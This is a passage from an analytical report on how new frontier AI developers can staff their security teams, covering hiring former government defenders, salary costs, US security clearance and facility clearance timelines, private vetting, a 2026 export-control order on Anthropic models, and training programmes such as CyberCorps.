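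Espionage explains much of the demand for experienced defenders. Prokerala's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected attempts to recruit or compromise employees through romance had nearly doubled in a year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all advised staff on avoiding such approaches. A company that believes foreign spies are approaching its engineers will want people who know how spies work, even if it has no hidden commercial motive.

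Technology companies also employ far more security staff than the AI laboratories, though their figures are hard to compare. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to a company-wide security programme, but most of them were product engineers fixing ordinary weaknesses. Meta has said that 40,000 people work on "safety and security", a total that includes many who review users' posts. Google's cloud white papers of the 2010s mentioned more than 500 full-time security and privacy specialists. That figure is old, but it is probably the closest of the three to the size of a security department in the ordinary sense. In 2022 Google also bought Mandiant, a firm known for investigating state intrusions, for $5.4 billion.

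Microsoft and Google help entrants somewhat by turning competent engineers into experienced defenders who are already used to corporate systems. These defenders are expensive to hire away because they hold shares in profitable companies. Google and Microsoft can also offer frontier laboratory jobs to defenders who want to work on AI security, so they don't have to change employer.

### Governments as a source of staff

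Former officials make up much of the pool of experienced defenders, and the US government has recently been releasing them faster than usual. Press accounts in 2025 reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves, had lost about 1,000 of its roughly 3,300 employees. That year the NSA also set out to cut up to 2,000 civilian employees. DiMolfetta's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* describes thousands of government employees and contractors suddenly out of work.

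The effect on the pool of recruits depends on how many people left beyond normal turnover and who they were. At its 2017 turnover rate, the NSA would lose about 2,000 people in a normal year. It could meet its target for cuts by not replacing them, in which case the supply of recruits would hardly change. If the cuts came on top of normal departures, the number of people leaving would have doubled for a year. Agencies that shrink through voluntary departures tend to lose people with good offers elsewhere, which would include experienced defenders. They also tend to lose staff close to retirement, some of whom want part-time advisory work and would not take night shifts.

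Government work on technology theft has shrunk too. According to Prokerala's summary of a *New York Times* report, the administration disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a joint team of the Justice and Commerce Departments that had brought charges in 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Its former investigators and prosecutors are plausible recruits for an insider-threat team. With fewer such investigators in government, companies may also have to detect more theft themselves, which would increase demand for security staff.

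Low pay makes it hard for government agencies to keep security staff. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just below $200,000 a year, about where Revelio's range for AI companies begins. An official at the top of that scale could earn up to two and a half times as much, not counting shares, in OpenAI's senior investigator post. LawAI, a research institute that studies AI and law, thinks that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists on competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive for the government, and likely impossible under existing pay ceilings.

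LawAI also found that most US expertise in AI security is outside government, in companies, universities, non-profit organisations and federally funded research centres. This is limited evidence about where experienced defenders work, because LawAI's definition includes anyone with technical expertise in AI risks to national security, such as researchers who study whether models behave as intended. Many of these researchers have never handled an espionage case. People who have spent years watching Chinese or Russian services are still more likely to be in the NSA, the CIA or the FBI.

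### Governments as competitors

Governments also want experts back. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of leading experts from outside government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*. The fact sheet gives no size, budget or starting date for the reserve.

LawAI had proposed a similar body, and its plan suggests how one might work. Experts would be vetted in advance, train together and join the government for short periods during a crisis, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Such a reserve would take little staff time from employers in quiet periods, but it could call people up when a developer most needs them, for example while a foreign intelligence service is attacking several laboratories at once. LawAI expects employers to resist lending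 staff in a crisis for this reason. The loss would be greater for a new developer. If two experienced defenders left for a month, an entrant with ten would lose 20% of its expertise, while an incumbent with 50 would lose 4%.

Reserve membership could still help a small company recruit. A former official who misses government work could join a start-up while remaining in the reserve, and might keep useful contacts with the agencies.

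The government is a weak competitor for permanent staff. Even its faster hiring procedures routinely take three to six months, not counting clearance delays. Federal conflict-of-interest rules also discourage people who have left agencies such as the NSA for AI companies from returning. They may have to sell their shares or options before taking a government post, which makes little sense for a short appointment.

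Foreign governments also compete for these staff. Zetter reports in *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* that a general from the United Arab Emirates invited the head of the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology unit, to move to Abu Dhabi with her entire team. He told her his country planned to invest a trillion dollars in AI for its defence ministry over a decade. The team were technologists, not necessarily experts on espionage, but an entrant could be bidding for similar people. China recruits covertly, and DiMolfetta describes its agents posing as consulting firms and recruiters to reach former US officials who need work. An entrant hiring one of these officials has to consider whether foreign agents have already approached them.

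On balance, the evidence suggests that people are moving from government to companies. Higher pay attracts them, and cuts have pushed them out of government. The reserve borrows people but does not reverse the movement. In the next few years, this shift helps entrants because more experienced defenders are looking for work or open to an offer. Over ten years, it could hurt entrants because agencies give junior staff their first experience of state attackers. The posts that agencies abolish in 2025 mean fewer people with a decade of that experience in 2035. Large technology companies could make up for part of the loss, but they would train people for their own needs first.

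### The cost of forty specialists

A new developer that hired 40 specialists at $500,000 each, the top of the reported salary range, would spend $20 million a year. The ten experienced defenders in RAND's SL4 minimum would cost $5 million a year at the same salary.

Twenty million dollars is a substantial share, about 10%, of the nearly $200 million that RAND's report cited for training Gemini Ultra in 2023. Training has become far more expensive since. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. After three years at that rate, $200 million would become about $2.8 billion, and $20 million would be only 0.7% of the total. This is an extrapolation, and a particular developer's budget could be several times higher or lower.

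| Training budget | $20 million a year as a share |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 2% |
| $2.8 billion | 0.7% |
| $5 billion | 0.4% |

An entrant that employs the team for two years before its first product appears would spend $40 million on salaries, or 1.4% of the $2.8 billion. Doubling everyone's salary would raise that to 2.9%. Employer taxes, recruiters' fees and employee shares would add more, but wages alone seem unlikely to keep out a company that can pay for the computers.

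Wages do limit how well a company can protect itself if it hopes to reach the frontier cheaply, through a better training method or by starting from a published model. If it had $100 million in total, it would spend a fifth of that each year on the 40 specialists. It could hire ten for 5% a year, but it would then depend heavily on each of them.

### What money does not buy

A start-up cannot match everything an incumbent offers just by paying a high salary. Anthropic's advert for the threat-intelligence engineer describes the company as among the targets that most interest state attackers and advanced criminal groups, which would appeal to someone who has built a career on tracking them. At a start-up without a notable model, the same person would spend months designing procedures and waiting. They would also see fewer attacks, so their knowledge could go out of date.

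Having colleagues also matters to recruits. The first experienced defender at a start-up has nobody to give a second opinion on an odd signal or take over at weekends. Anthropic made 56 counterintelligence hires between 2024 and mid-November 2026, so a new hire there can expect to have colleagues even if some of those people have left. Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer also exchanges information with other companies and government agencies. These exchanges depend largely on personal trust, which a start-up has to earn before it can take part. Making a well-connected defender its first security hire may be the quickest way to do so.

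A new developer can recruit a small group together, as the UAE general did. Hiring a respected leader who brings three former colleagues solves the problem of isolation and shortens the search. However, the four may also leave together, and they may share blind spots, for instance if all of them spent their careers on networks and none on human sources.

Shares are harder for an entrant to match. Anthropic's became publicly tradable in November 2026, so its employees' shares have a market price. Suppose Anthropic offers a defender $200,000 a year in shares, and an entrant offers shares with the same nominal value that nobody can yet sell. A cautious candidate might value the entrant's shares at half that amount and ask for another $100,000 a year in cash. For ten people, that adds $1 million a year. Unlike the basic salary, only the entrant has to pay this premium, so it is a barrier even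 in Stigler's narrow sense, though a small one. Some candidates will instead prefer the entrant because its shares could multiply in value.

A new developer has some recruiting advantages of its own. Huxiu quotes a recruiter of security staff who complains that security teams have no veto and that executives do as they like. A new developer can give its security chief a veto from the start, and can design its offices, networks and research habits around protection before staff get used to more convenient arrangements. Many experienced defenders have spent years trying to fix systems that others built carelessly, and would find this appealing. The offer is credible only if the founders accept real delays for security.

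A sense of mission could draw experienced defenders to either an established laboratory or a newcomer. Former intelligence officers often want their work to serve national security, and may think it matters most at a leading laboratory. Others distrust a particular incumbent's leadership or politics, and a newcomer can appeal to them if it has a clear purpose, such as building models for hospitals or for government. No survey shows how experienced defenders weigh these motives against pay.

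### Ordinary competition and deliberate denial

Incumbents that hire experienced defenders leave fewer for everyone else. This is ordinary competition if each company hires people because it needs their work, but it would not be if an incumbent hired them, or drove up their pay, to keep them from rivals.

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit by raising its rivals' costs, even when its own costs rise too, if the market price goes up by more than its own average cost. One way to do this is to push up wages across the industry. In an American case that economists often cite, large mechanised coal mines were accused of supporting a high industry-wide wage because it hurt smaller mines, which used more labour per tonne.

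Higher security salaries would likewise burden an entrant more than an incumbent, relative to sales. Suppose an incumbent has 100 specialists and sales of $10 billion, while an entrant has 40 specialists and sales of $50 million. A $100,000 rise in the going salary would cost the incumbent $10 million, or 0.1% of its sales, and the entrant $4 million, or 8%. But $4 million is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run, so it would rarely decide whether the entrant stays in business. The rise would also hardly affect the price of AI services, so the incumbent would gain almost nothing from spending the extra $10 million.

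Hiring the experienced defenders themselves would hurt rivals more but cost far more. Hiring 2,000 of them, the middle of the range estimated above, at $500,000 each would cost $1 billion a year. The incumbent would also have to hire the 100 to 400 more who would become available each year. In addition, California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

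An incumbent that hired security specialists to keep them from competitors would leave traces. It might pay specialists who had little to do, put them on long paid leave when they resigned, or sign recruiters to exclusive contracts. Reporting from late 2026 contains no such signs for security staff. Anthropic and OpenAI were still advertising for investigators and engineers in November, which suggests they had work for more people than they had hired. Falkenberg's remark about AI firms snapping up talent describes the result of their hiring and isn't evidence of why they hired.

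## Getting staff cleared or vetted, and how long it takes

A developer's staff do not need security clearances to protect its own weights, because the weights are private property and not classified. They do need clearances to take on classified work, such as adapting a model for an intelligence agency, and to read classified threat reports, which might identify a supplier whose equipment a foreign service has tampered with. US law does not currently require a clearance for everyone who handles a frontier model's weights, but a future rule could.

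A company that only wants threat reports can manage with a few cleared employees, but they may not repeat what they read to uncleared colleagues. For example, an analyst who learns from a classified report that a brand of network switch has a back door cannot tell an uncleared engineer why the switch must be removed. Agencies sometimes release a version of a report without the secret details, and they publish other warnings openly, as they did with the advisory on distillation. A developer without cleared staff still receives many warnings, but probably misses the most specific and recent ones.

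A start-up cannot get security clearances for its staff only to keep Chinese agents away from its model weights. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles most US clearances for companies and their staff. According to Jones's guide for employers, *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA drops applications if the work requires background checks but not access to classified information.

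### From sponsor to secure room

A company needs a facility clearance from the government to hold classified work and employ cleared people on it. The company cannot apply for this clearance itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it and show that the work requires classified access.

DCSA then examines who owns and controls the company. The company has 20 days to submit its governance documents and forms, and 45 days to submit clearance applications and fingerprints for its key managers. A senior manager, a facility security officer and the head of the insider-threat programme must hold clearances, though one person may hold more than one of these posts. An investor with a veto on the board can also count as a key manager, and DCSA decides whether that person needs a clearance. Jones reports that DCSA returns 67% of packages as incomplete. One common mistake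 is to send a chart of the company's staff instead of its owners.

After a company meets the deadlines, its key managers' clearances must still come through, it must resolve any foreign-ownership problem, and a DCSA representative must hold an orientation meeting, according to DCSA slides (2023). DCSA declines to estimate how long all this takes. Undated Department of Defense slides give an average of 180 days, but they also put a Top Secret clearance at 80 days, a third of the current figure, so they probably date from a time when processing was faster.

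Foreign investment can delay a company's facility clearance by most of a year. MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2026), which drew on interviews and questionnaires across the defence industry, found that foreign-ownership review and mitigation commonly take 40 weeks or more. Mitigation means legal arrangements that keep a foreign owner away from classified work. Companies take months just to complete the foreign-ownership form, partly because it covers any agreement with a foreign person. A new AI developer needs billions of dollars, and foreign sovereign funds are among the investors able to supply them. Taking their money might get a data centre built sooner but delay the facility clearance.

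Employees other than the key managers normally apply for clearance after the company has its own. The table shows DCSA's latest averages for company staff, as reported by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site. The figures for secure rooms and classified computer systems come from the March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which officials and contractors discuss industrial security.

| Step | Top Secret | Secret |
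|---|---|---|
| Finding a sponsor | No official figure | No official figure |
| Facility clearance | No current figure; 180 days in older slides | No current figure; 180 days in older slides |
| Foreign-ownership review, if needed | Commonly 40 weeks or more | Commonly 40 weeks or more |
| Employee's application | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Decision | 126 days | 117 days |
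| **Employee's clearance in total** | **243 days** | **197 days** |
| Approval of a secure room | 12 to 18 months | 12 to 18 months |
| Approval of a classified computer system | 64 days | 64 days |

An employee's Top Secret clearance takes about eight months. A Secret clearance takes about six and a half, only 46 days less. More than half of the wait comes after the investigation, while officials decide whether to grant the clearance. DCSA told NISPPAC that it had worked through its backlog of investigations and sent many cases to those officials. By March 2026, 12,000 cases were awaiting a decision.

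Some cases take far longer than these averages. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* gives an average of 60 days for the fastest 90% of Top Secret-level investigations, while DCSA's average for all company cases is 97 days. If the two groups are similar, the slowest tenth must average about 430 days, because 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 430 = 97. An entrant that has ten people investigated has a 65% chance that at least one will fall into that slowest tenth, so it should not let an important job depend on one person whose clearance is pending.

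Older figures are harder to trust. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Agencies have since changed how they calculate timeliness. DCSA also used to report only the fastest 90% of cases. It now includes slower ones, so its new totals look worse than earlier ones even where the process has not slowed.

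Staff with a Top Secret clearance need further approval to see sensitive compartmented information, the most closely held intelligence, which includes much of what agencies know about foreign hackers and spies. In November 2025, LawAI estimated that a Top Secret clearance with compartmented access takes six months to over a year, and a Secret clearance several months. Contractors complained to NISPPAC in 2026 that the military departments had made no progress in over a year on the slow nomination process for compartmented access. But an Air Force pilot program cut processing times by 60% to 80%, so much of the delay seems to come from administration rather than the checks themselves.

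Getting a secure room approved can take longer than any other step. A company with a facility clearance still needs separate approval for each room used for classified material. The table's figure of 12 to 18 months comes from an industry representative, not DCSA, but MITRE also found that approval times for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence were uneven and unpredictable. Some DCSA regions won't review a room's computer system until they have approved the room, while others review both at once.

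An entrant can avoid building a room for classified material if its staff read the material elsewhere. About 40% of company facilities in the programme hold no classified material. A pilot scheme also lets small contractors do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's approved premises and systems. This would suit a developer that wants a few people to read threat reports, but it would be less useful to one that has to run a large model on classified data, since a shared room is unlikely to have enough computers.

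### Finding a first sponsor

The sponsorship rule puts newcomers at a disadvantage. An agency has no reason to sponsor a company that has no classified work, and the company cannot do classified work without a clearance. A start-up may also struggle to win its first contract because competitors already have cleared staff and could start immediately.

The rule still leaves new entrants some ways to get cleared. An agency can sponsor a bidder before awarding the contract if the bidder needs classified information to prepare its offer. A cleared contractor can sponsor a subcontractor, so an entrant might obtain its clearance by supplying a model to a large defence company. DCSA can also grant a limited clearance for a single contract if the agency shows a compelling need and accepts the risk. But MITRE found that agencies are often unwilling to sponsor companies or do not understand how, and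 that they rarely issue the necessary security specification while companies are still bidding.

A newcomer with an attractive model can still find a government customer fairly quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it and other AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. But xAI had a famous founder and, by then, a competitive model. An entrant that wants clearances before it trains its first model has much less to offer a sponsor.

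Companies that want threat reports without a contract may be able to get them through a Department of Homeland Security programme that shares classified information with private operators of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether an AI start-up would qualify, and approval under the programme does not count as a facility clearance for other work.

Established contractors also have an advantage in dealing with DCSA. Several told MITRE that they had good relationships with its staff but had needed time to build them, and MITRE concluded that this puts new entrants at a disadvantage. They also said that regional offices reached different decisions on the same facts. A newcomer, unlike an experienced contractor, learns which documents its local office expects only when the office returns its package. If incumbents got their clearances through existing government business, this counts as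 a barrier even in Stigler's sense, though a small one. Incumbents that started from nothing once faced the same difficulties.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Hiring people who already hold clearances saves the most time, provided that the entrant has or is obtaining a facility clearance. Within the Defense Department, transferring a cleared person's approval to a new organisation takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The entrant gains most by putting such people in the posts whose holders must be cleared before it can get its facility clearance. A finance chief whose clearance lapsed years ago, for example, could delay the facility clearance.

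A key manager who has gone more than 24 months without a clearance has to complete a new application, and the same generally applies to other staff. Of the estimated 1,000 to 4,000 experienced defenders who have left government and similar employers over ten years, only the 200 to 800 who left in the last two years are sure to fall within that limit. Some of the others will have kept their clearances by working for contractors, but many former officials now at banks or technology companies would have to apply again.

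People with a current clearance can also have trouble changing jobs, because the government now checks their records continuously and an unresolved alert can stop a transfer to a new programme. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timetable for resolving these alerts. Executive orders have also removed clearances from former intelligence officials on company boards, and industry representatives told NISPPAC that they had received no guidance on these orders. An entrant that depends on one prominent former official for its access to secrets could lose that access for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

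Interim clearances let people start work while the investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers undergoing vetting do not have to wait for the final decision. However, only about half of the agencies supplied data, and many of these workers never see classified information. By the end of fiscal 2028, the government aims to make most of these preliminary decisions within 45 days for high-risk posts and 25 days for moderate-risk ones. An interim Top Secret clearance could therefore save around six months.

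DCSA can also grant interim facility clearances, at its sole discretion, but not to a company with an unresolved foreign-ownership problem. If a key manager's interim clearance fails, the company must remove that manager or lose its own interim clearance. Interim clearances tend not to cover compartmented intelligence, so they are more useful for starting a contract than for learning about foreign intelligence services' methods.

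### People who cannot get a clearance

Few applicants are refused. The director of the office that hears contractors' appeals told NISPPAC that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. This figure excludes people who never apply because they know they would not qualify.

Non-citizens are by far the largest such group in AI. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities are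 foreign.

Many foreign-born researchers have become US citizens and can apply for clearances. If half of the 70% had done so, about a third of leading researchers would still be ineligible. Requiring clearances for everyone with access to the weights would then exclude far more researchers than security staff. Experienced defenders from the NSA, the CIA or the FBI are already citizens. But an entrant that insists on US clearances loses a useful source of recruits, because most defenders from allied services, such as Britain's GCHQ, are not US citizens.

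Past drug use rules out some candidates and discourages others, and LawAI notes that this affects Silicon Valley in particular. Officials also consider debts, foreign loyalties and foreign relatives, so an application from a naturalised citizen whose family lives abroad can take longer.

### The June 2026 export-control letter

Non-citizens can lose access to a model even at a company that does no classified work. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company switched off both models for every customer because it could not separate its users by nationality at short notice.

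Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the order came after Amazon raised concerns about ways around the models' safeguards. The order had nothing to do with the loyalty of Anthropic's employees. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after two weeks of talks, it lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

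The legal basis for the order was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology, or treated remote use as an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The department has not given up the power it claimed, so another developer could receive a similar letter.

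A letter like this could disrupt an entrant's security as well as its research. If three of the ten custodians in the minimum team were foreign nationals and suddenly lost access, the other seven could cover only 12,250 of the 17,520 hours a year that the two-person rule requires, or 70%. The company would have to close the protected area for part of each day or break the two-person rule. It could reduce this risk by making sure enough custodians are citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules normally treat like citizens.

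Getting individual export licences is slow because each application covers one person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some licence exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, and the stricter rules for military technology include a policy of refusing them licences. Just Security recommends a technology control plan, a written set of rules about who may use which systems, so that only the few people in the most sensitive posts need a licence.

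### Microsoft's digital escorts

When employers cannot find enough people who are both cleared and skilled, they sometimes have cleared staff supervise uncleared engineers. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had done this for nearly a decade on cloud systems it ran for the Defense Department. Engineers in China helped maintain the systems but could not access them directly, so they described the work to Americans with clearances, called digital escorts, who entered the commands.

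Many escorts could not judge what they were entering. Some were former soldiers with little programming experience, and one advertised job paid $18 an hour, or about $37,000 a year. One escort told ProPublica that the team trusted that the engineers' work was not malicious but could not really tell. The reporting did not establish that anyone had stolen data this way. Within days of the report, Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China to support the Defense Department's cloud.

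The arrangement satisfied a rule about who could touch the system, but the cleared person could not have stopped a skilled attacker. An AI developer could make the same mistake under the SL5 Standard, which lets people without the highest vetting enter a Red Zone under escort. A guard can see that a visiting researcher has not plugged in a storage device, but cannot tell whether the researcher's code is training a model or copying it.

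Escorts for technical staff need enough skill to understand the work, which makes them scarce and expensive. A developer can manage with fewer skilled escorts if it allows only code that other engineers have already reviewed and signed. The escort then only has to watch for physical tampering, which a careful person can learn to do without years of engineering experience.

### Vetting staff privately

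A developer that vets staff privately can start without a sponsor and include non-citizens. The SL5 Standard divides staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to their access to protected models and critical systems. At SenL-1, the company carries out basic checks, reviews the employee's activity periodically and relies on an ordinary confidentiality agreement. At SenL-4 and SenL-5, vetting officers interview the candidate and referees and verify what they say. The company then monitors the person intensively, and some restrictions continue after they leave. The standard's "Private SF-86" imitates the government's SF-86, a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, finances, past jobs and drug use that applicants for clearances complete.

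Private vetting can be much faster because the employer controls the queue. Suppose a thorough check of one person takes a vetting officer 40 hours. Two officers could vet the first ten people in about six weeks, whereas a Top Secret clearance takes eight months on average. Vetting 100 people would take 4,000 hours, a little over a year's work for two officers. These officers would be in addition to the 48-person team, but their salaries would cost far less than leaving a data centre idle.

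A company cannot check everything that a government can. It has no access to intelligence files that might identify a candidate's friend as a foreign agent, and federal law bars most private employers from screening applicants with lie detectors. An applicant who lies on a private form usually loses only the job, whereas lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the closest that a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, but suggest that developers may still need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers to reach SL5.

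Government vetting also misses spies. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI each spied for Moscow for years while holding a high clearance. No public study compares how many spies each kind of vetting catches, so the size of the gap is unknown.

Nevo's example of employees who are each 98% certain to be loyal illustrates how much the gap might matter. The table adds two invented assumptions, that private vetting screens out half of disloyal candidates and that government vetting screens out three-quarters.

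| Vetting | Chance of a leak with 50 people | Chance of a leak with 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Nevo's assumption | 64% | 18% |
| Private | 39% | 10% |
| Government | 22% | 5% |

With these figures, a developer that gives access to 10 privately vetted people is safer than one that gives it to 50 people with government clearances. A new developer that cannot get clearances can make up for much of the difference by limiting access, which is easier before researchers are used to having it.

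The depth of vetting can also vary with the job. Just Security proposes checking most employees only for immigration status and against government sanctions lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, business and personal ties to certain countries. Only the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face the full questionnaire and continuous monitoring.

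### Employment law and government help

California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, limits what a company can investigate in secret. Its Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to report on a candidate's character and way of life. The employer must describe the inquiry in writing, get the candidate's written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject.

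A developer can avoid some of these duties by using its own investigators. This favours companies large enough to employ them, while a small entrant would be more likely to hire an outside firm. An entrant could also set up its protected site in another state, though it would have to persuade its researchers to move.

US law generally forbids employers to reject refugees and many permanent residents for not being citizens, unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. It is also illegal to reject someone because of their national origin. A vetting officer can ask about a candidate's continuing contact with a foreign government, but should not treat birth in China as evidence of disloyalty.

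The federal government has offered to help with vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June memorandum that also ordered the reserve of AI experts, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, or by early October. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". Just Security suggests that agencies could check candidates against secret files and give the company only a recommendation. The company would then have no counterintelligence report to disclose, but would benefit from records that private investigators can't see.

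The memorandum does not promise this help to any particular company. It sets no standard or deadline for the checks, and no number of people the agencies must vet. It also directs the partnerships at "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies", which gives an incumbent a stronger claim than an entrant that has not yet trained a leading model. An entrant would have a better chance if it asked for checks on only its ten custodians, but it would still need private vetting for everyone else.

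## Training engineers who have not faced intelligence services

An entrant that cannot hire enough experienced defenders can try to train its own. Courses and practice can prepare a good engineer for most jobs on the 48-person minimum team, but the ten posts RAND lists for people with experience of state attackers are harder to fill this way.

### What courses can teach

Students can learn secure architecture in a classroom because its principles are public. These include how to divide a network, limit what each account may do, and configure servers to run only signed code. Students can also learn detection there by writing rules that search activity logs for attackers' known techniques and testing them on recordings of past attacks. Hardware security requires only a modest laboratory, where students can practise extracting a secret key from a chip by measuring its power use, on equipment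 that costs a few hundred dollars.

Some universities give students real or realistic incidents to work on. NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2025 Biennial Report* (2026) describes a centre at Oregon State University, modelled on a teaching hospital, where students spend a year defending schools, local governments and charties under professional supervision. At the University of South Florida, trainees investigate realistic incidents without set tools or instructions, so they have to reason for themselves. Both programmes should produce better junior analysts, but the Oregon State students will mostly defend against criminals, because a foreign intelligence service has little reason to break into a school district.

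Deciding when to remove an intruder is harder to teach. An analyst's instinct is to do it immediately, but a patient state attacker usually keeps several ways in, and closing one warns the attacker to use the others. Experienced defenders may watch for days or weeks while they map every route, then close them all in one night. If they wait too long, they lose the data they were protecting. Investigating an employee takes similar judgement. An engineer who copies unusual files at midnight may be careless, about to change jobs, or working for a foreign service, and a clumsy interview can alert a spy or drive away an innocent colleague. People learn to make these decisions by watching someone who has made them before.

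Hired testers can imitate only some of what intelligence services do. Ladish (2024) argued in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that state attackers are much better than even the top penetration testers, and can do illegal things that testers cannot, such as placing a spy on the staff. Ladish had worked on Anthropic's security team.

### Time to competence

No study seems to have measured how long it takes to turn an engineer into an experienced defender. The closest published figure is for beginners. ClearanceJobs reports that a 12-month Pentagon apprenticeship could prepare people for junior monitoring jobs. Employers' requirements give a rough idea of the later stages. The SL5 Task Force asks people joining its training stream for at least three years of security or infrastructure engineering, and Anthropic asks for five years of experience from a threat-intelligence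 engineer.

The estimates below extrapolate from those figures. They assume that the trainee works full-time beside an experienced defender.

| Starting point | Useful under supervision | Handles ordinary attacks alone | Experienced defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| New graduate | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years or more |
| Strong software engineer | 3 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 4 years |
| Corporate security engineer | A few weeks | Already does | 1 to 2 years |

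A strong software engineer can soon help to build a code-signing system or a secure enclave for model weights, but needs longer to learn investigation. Corporate security engineers lack only experience with state attackers, and are the best candidates for an entrant that needs staff quickly. Graduates of good degree courses seem ready for entry-level work. In NSF's survey of CyberCorps graduates who had recently finished their government service, only 14% said their employer had sent them on remedial training. Completing a short course is weaker evidence that someone is ready. Butrymowicz (2026), in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt*, describes a cybersecurity programme that was backed by respected colleges and then abruptly shut down.

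The last column also depends on how often the company detects a state intrusion. If an entrant detects one every two years on average, and the intrusions come at random, a two-year trainee has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of finishing without having worked on a case. The same person at Google or Microsoft would probably see many.

### CyberCorps and its unplaced graduates

CyberCorps is a US government scholarship that pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. In return, graduates work in government, or for certain approved bodies, for as long as they held the scholarship. It produced 5,341 graduates between 2001 and October 2025, and took on between 339 and 477 new students a year from 2018 to 2024.

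Only some graduates go to agencies where they are likely to face state attackers. Of the 4,724 graduates with recorded placements, 846 went to the NSA. The NSA, CIA, FBI and CISA together took 1,167, a quarter of all placements, or about 50 people a year. Many become available to companies fairly soon. Among 440 alumni who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, 48% had left their first post within three years, though some had only changed jobs inside the same agency.

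NSF reports a placement rate of 95.3%, but this excludes 410 graduates still looking for work. Including them lowers the rate to 88%. Of the students who started in 2021, 155 had found a post by October 2025 and 86 were still looking.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, agencies withdrew job offers in 2025 because of budget cuts. CyberCorps graduates have 18 months to find a qualifying job before their scholarship turns into a loan. Defense One (2025) quotes a student who faced an unexpected $150,000 of debt and no longer wanted to work for the government. MeriTalk's *OPM, NSF Defer Job Obligations for CyberCorps Graduates Amid Shutdown* reports that in November 2025 the programme's managers postponed the deadline for graduates who would otherwise have had to repay. CISA then cancelled 100 internships planned for summer 2026 because its parent department had no funding. CyberScoop's *CISA cancels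 summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse* adds that the government's personnel office still expected to place nearly all eligible participants within a couple of months.

Hiring has since slowly resumed. *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an agency trying to rebuild after its cuts. Professors who run CyberCorps programmes had already asked for shorter clearance waits, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

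NSF paused enrolment in the scholarship in autumn 2025 and recorded only 64 new students that year, compared with 477 in 2024, so employers will probably have fewer graduates to hire in 2027 and 2028. In July 2026 NSF made its first awards under an expanded version of the scholarship that also covers the security of AI systems.

An entrant could hire some of the unplaced graduates now. A job at a private AI company would not normally count as government service, so the entrant might have to cover a debt of up to $150,000 per graduate. It could afford that, but each graduate would still need about five years of training.

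### Signals-intelligence service

Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit of Israel's armed forces, gives people in their late teens and early twenties responsibility for real operations. Conscripts typically serve for two to three years, and many technical staff stay longer. Israel does not publish the unit's size, but a common press estimate is about 5,000 soldiers. If that is right and they serve four years on average, about 1,250 leave each year. That is more than twice the yearly intake of CyberCorps, although many of them will have been linguists and analysts.

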